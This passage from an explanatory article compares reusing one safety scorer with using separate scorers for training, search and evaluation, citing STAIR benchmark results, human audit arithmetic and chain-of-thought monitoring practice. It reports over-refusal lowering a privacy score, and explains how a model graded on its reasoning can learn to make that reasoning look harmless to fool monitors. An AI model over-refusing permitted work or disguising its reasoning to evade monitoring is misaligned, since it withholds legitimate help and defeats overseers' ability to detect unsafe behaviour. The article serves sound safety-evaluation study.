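A safe answer has S = 1, so its score is 2 + H, which lies between 1 and 3. An unsafe answer has S = −1, so its score is −2 − H, which lies between −3 and −1. Every safe answer therefore scores above every unsafe one, which reward minus λ times cost does not guarantee. Among unsafe answers, the score falls as helpfulness rises, so detailed instructions for a crime score lower than vague ones.

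The score of each final answer feeds back to the steps that led to it, and a step's value is the average over the paths through it. The researchers used these values twice:

- For training, they paired good and bad next steps that followed the same earlier reasoning, and ran DPO on the pairs. They repeated the whole process three times, with the latest model building new trees each time.
- For search, they took 70,000 pairs from the trees of all three rounds and trained a process reward model, a scorer that can judge unfinished reasoning. They built it from the final policy by replacing its last layer.

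The safety score in the table below is the average over two kinds of jailbreak on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the responses, and 1 is the best possible score. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests over GPT-4's.

| Model | StrongREJECT | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.405 | 25.6% |
| After the reasoning examples | 0.654 | 31.2% |
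| After round 1 | 0.696 | 34.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.797 | 36.2% |
| After round 3 | 0.880 | 38.7% |
| Round 3 with beam search | 0.939 | Above 41% |

Beam search closed about half of the gap to a perfect safety score that remained after training. This counts against the strongest form of the blind-spot argument, which holds that search with a related scorer adds no protection. One likely reason is that a policy doesn't always behave as it was trained to. It may write an unsafe answer that its own scorer would rate as unsafe, and search can filter out such answers.

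Zhang and colleagues didn't test an independent scorer, so their experiment doesn't show what one would have achieved. The trained model's remaining failures could be a mixture of lapses, which the related scorer can catch, and blind spots, which it can't. If so, an independent scorer might have closed more of the gap.

The grading isn't fully independent either. GPT-4o wrote the first reasoning examples and later graded the StrongREJECT responses, so the model may have picked up habits that GPT-4o rates well. StrongREJECT also rewards refusal, and the researchers used only the harmful half of XSTest, so neither test would detect unnecessary refusals. The higher AlpacaEval win rate makes widespread refusal unlikely, but STAIR's score on InfoFlow, a privacy test, fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third. The researchers attribute another method's low InfoFlow score to over-refusal,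 and milder over-refusal may have affected STAIR.

### The case for reuse

The main attraction of reuse is that it saves human labels. STAIR trained its process reward model on search trees it had already built, so it needed no new labels. Safety labels are scarce, and a cost model seems to need many of them, as Ji, Chen and colleagues found with images and text. A developer with few labels may do better to train one good cost model than several poor ones.

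Using one scorer also takes less training, storage and maintenance, and it keeps the stages consistent. A policy learns to write responses that its training cost model scores as safe, but a different cost model may score them as unsafe. In one test by Pandit and colleagues, a system that used their cost model for training and the Safe RLHF cost model for filtering would have discarded more than three quarters of its output, and the remaining responses would have been hardly any safer.

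These arguments apply to training and search but are weaker for evaluation, where a scorer that agrees with the training scorer gives uninformative results.

### Ways to separate scorers, and what each one costs

The simplest way to get separate scorers is to split the preference data and train one cost model on each part, so that an odd label or an unlucky random start affects only one model. All pairs from the same prompt should go in the same part, because otherwise the same responses would end up in both. Each model then learns from fewer labels and makes more mistakes. The models also share annotators and guidelines, so splitting doesn't help with harms that the guidelines leave out.

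Separate scorers differ more when they are built on different base models. In controlled tests by Malik and colleagues, the base model largely determined how well a reward model judged mathematics, regardless of the preference data it was trained on. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 beat some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. If scorers inherit strengths from their base models, they presumably inherit weaknesses too, so scorers with different bases should share fewer of them.

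PPO gave poor results when the policy and the reward model had different origins. It is also awkward to set up when the two use different tokenizers, and Malik and colleagues avoided such combinations altogether. Search doesn't seem to have this problem, since benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 performance across scorers from many sources. A sensible arrangement would be to train with a scorer from the policy's own family and to search or evaluate with one from another.

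**Refreshing the scorers each round**, as Safe RLHF does, requires new labels every time, and no later round corrects the final policy. STAIR's results give some idea of the value of fresh data. Three rounds, each with trees from the latest model, reached 0.880 on StrongREJECT, while a single round on all the prompts reached 0.734. But STAIR's model rates its own answers, so these rounds add no outside judgement. If the model rates a harmful answer as safe, nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

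**A frozen held-out scorer** needs only one extra network, and because it never changes, a developer can compare results from different months. It gradually becomes less reliable as policies' outputs move away from the text it was trained on. It also loses its independence if developers use it to make decisions. Someone who trains 20 candidate policies and releases the one with the best held-out score has used that scorer for selection, even though no policy was trained on it.

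The same leakage affects public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and on their new benchmark correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the old benchmark. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new one, although it was designed to be harder.

A second cost model can't serve as both an independent filter and an independent grader, because as a grader it would pass every response it had let through as a filter. A developer with only enough labels to train two cost models therefore has to use the second either to filter, which makes the responses safer, or to grade, which makes the measurement more trustworthy, unless they pay people to do the grading.

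**Human audits** are the most expensive check per response. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, auditors have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A second, independent cost model can help by flagging responses for them to read. In the filtering example, 983 responses pass the original cost model after training, and 30 of them are harmful. If the second model flags about 25 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones, auditors have about 168 to read. They would find about five times as many harmful responses as they would by reading 168 at random. They would still miss any harm that both cost models miss, so some of the audited responses should be chosen at random.

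### Signals that laboratories keep out of training

Large developers have applied the same principle to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. They monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a scorer also reads it during training, the model can learn to earn reward by making its reasoning look harmless instead of behaving well, which makes the monitor much less useful.

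In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. These graders count as scorers here because their scores help set the reward.

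OpenAI had already found that such a separation can fail by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that graders could read the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, says the problem was limited but affected released models. OpenAI fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The outside reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A developer that relies on a withheld signal therefore has to check that the training system withholds it.

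STAIR partly follows this rule. During training, the model rates only the final answer, and reasoning steps get their scores from the answers they lead to. During search, however, the process reward model scores the reasoning itself, and responses whose reasoning scores well are favored. Search doesn't change the policy's weights, but it affects which reasoning reaches a later monitor. If the monitor and the process reward model both score the same reassuring phrases favorably, the monitor will be less likely to flag the responses that search has selected.

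OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader separation by stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls after release. It measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment, so that it can notice if training has damaged the signal the monitors rely on.

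Developers can also have another company run the evaluation. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic had each run their internal safety tests on the other's public models. A company can't have tuned its training to tests it has never seen, but two companies with similar ideas about harm may overlook the same problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the assessors will have access to some internal resources, such as model checkpoints and training data. One claim Apollo will examine is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, which tests of the finished model alone can't settle. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level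 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
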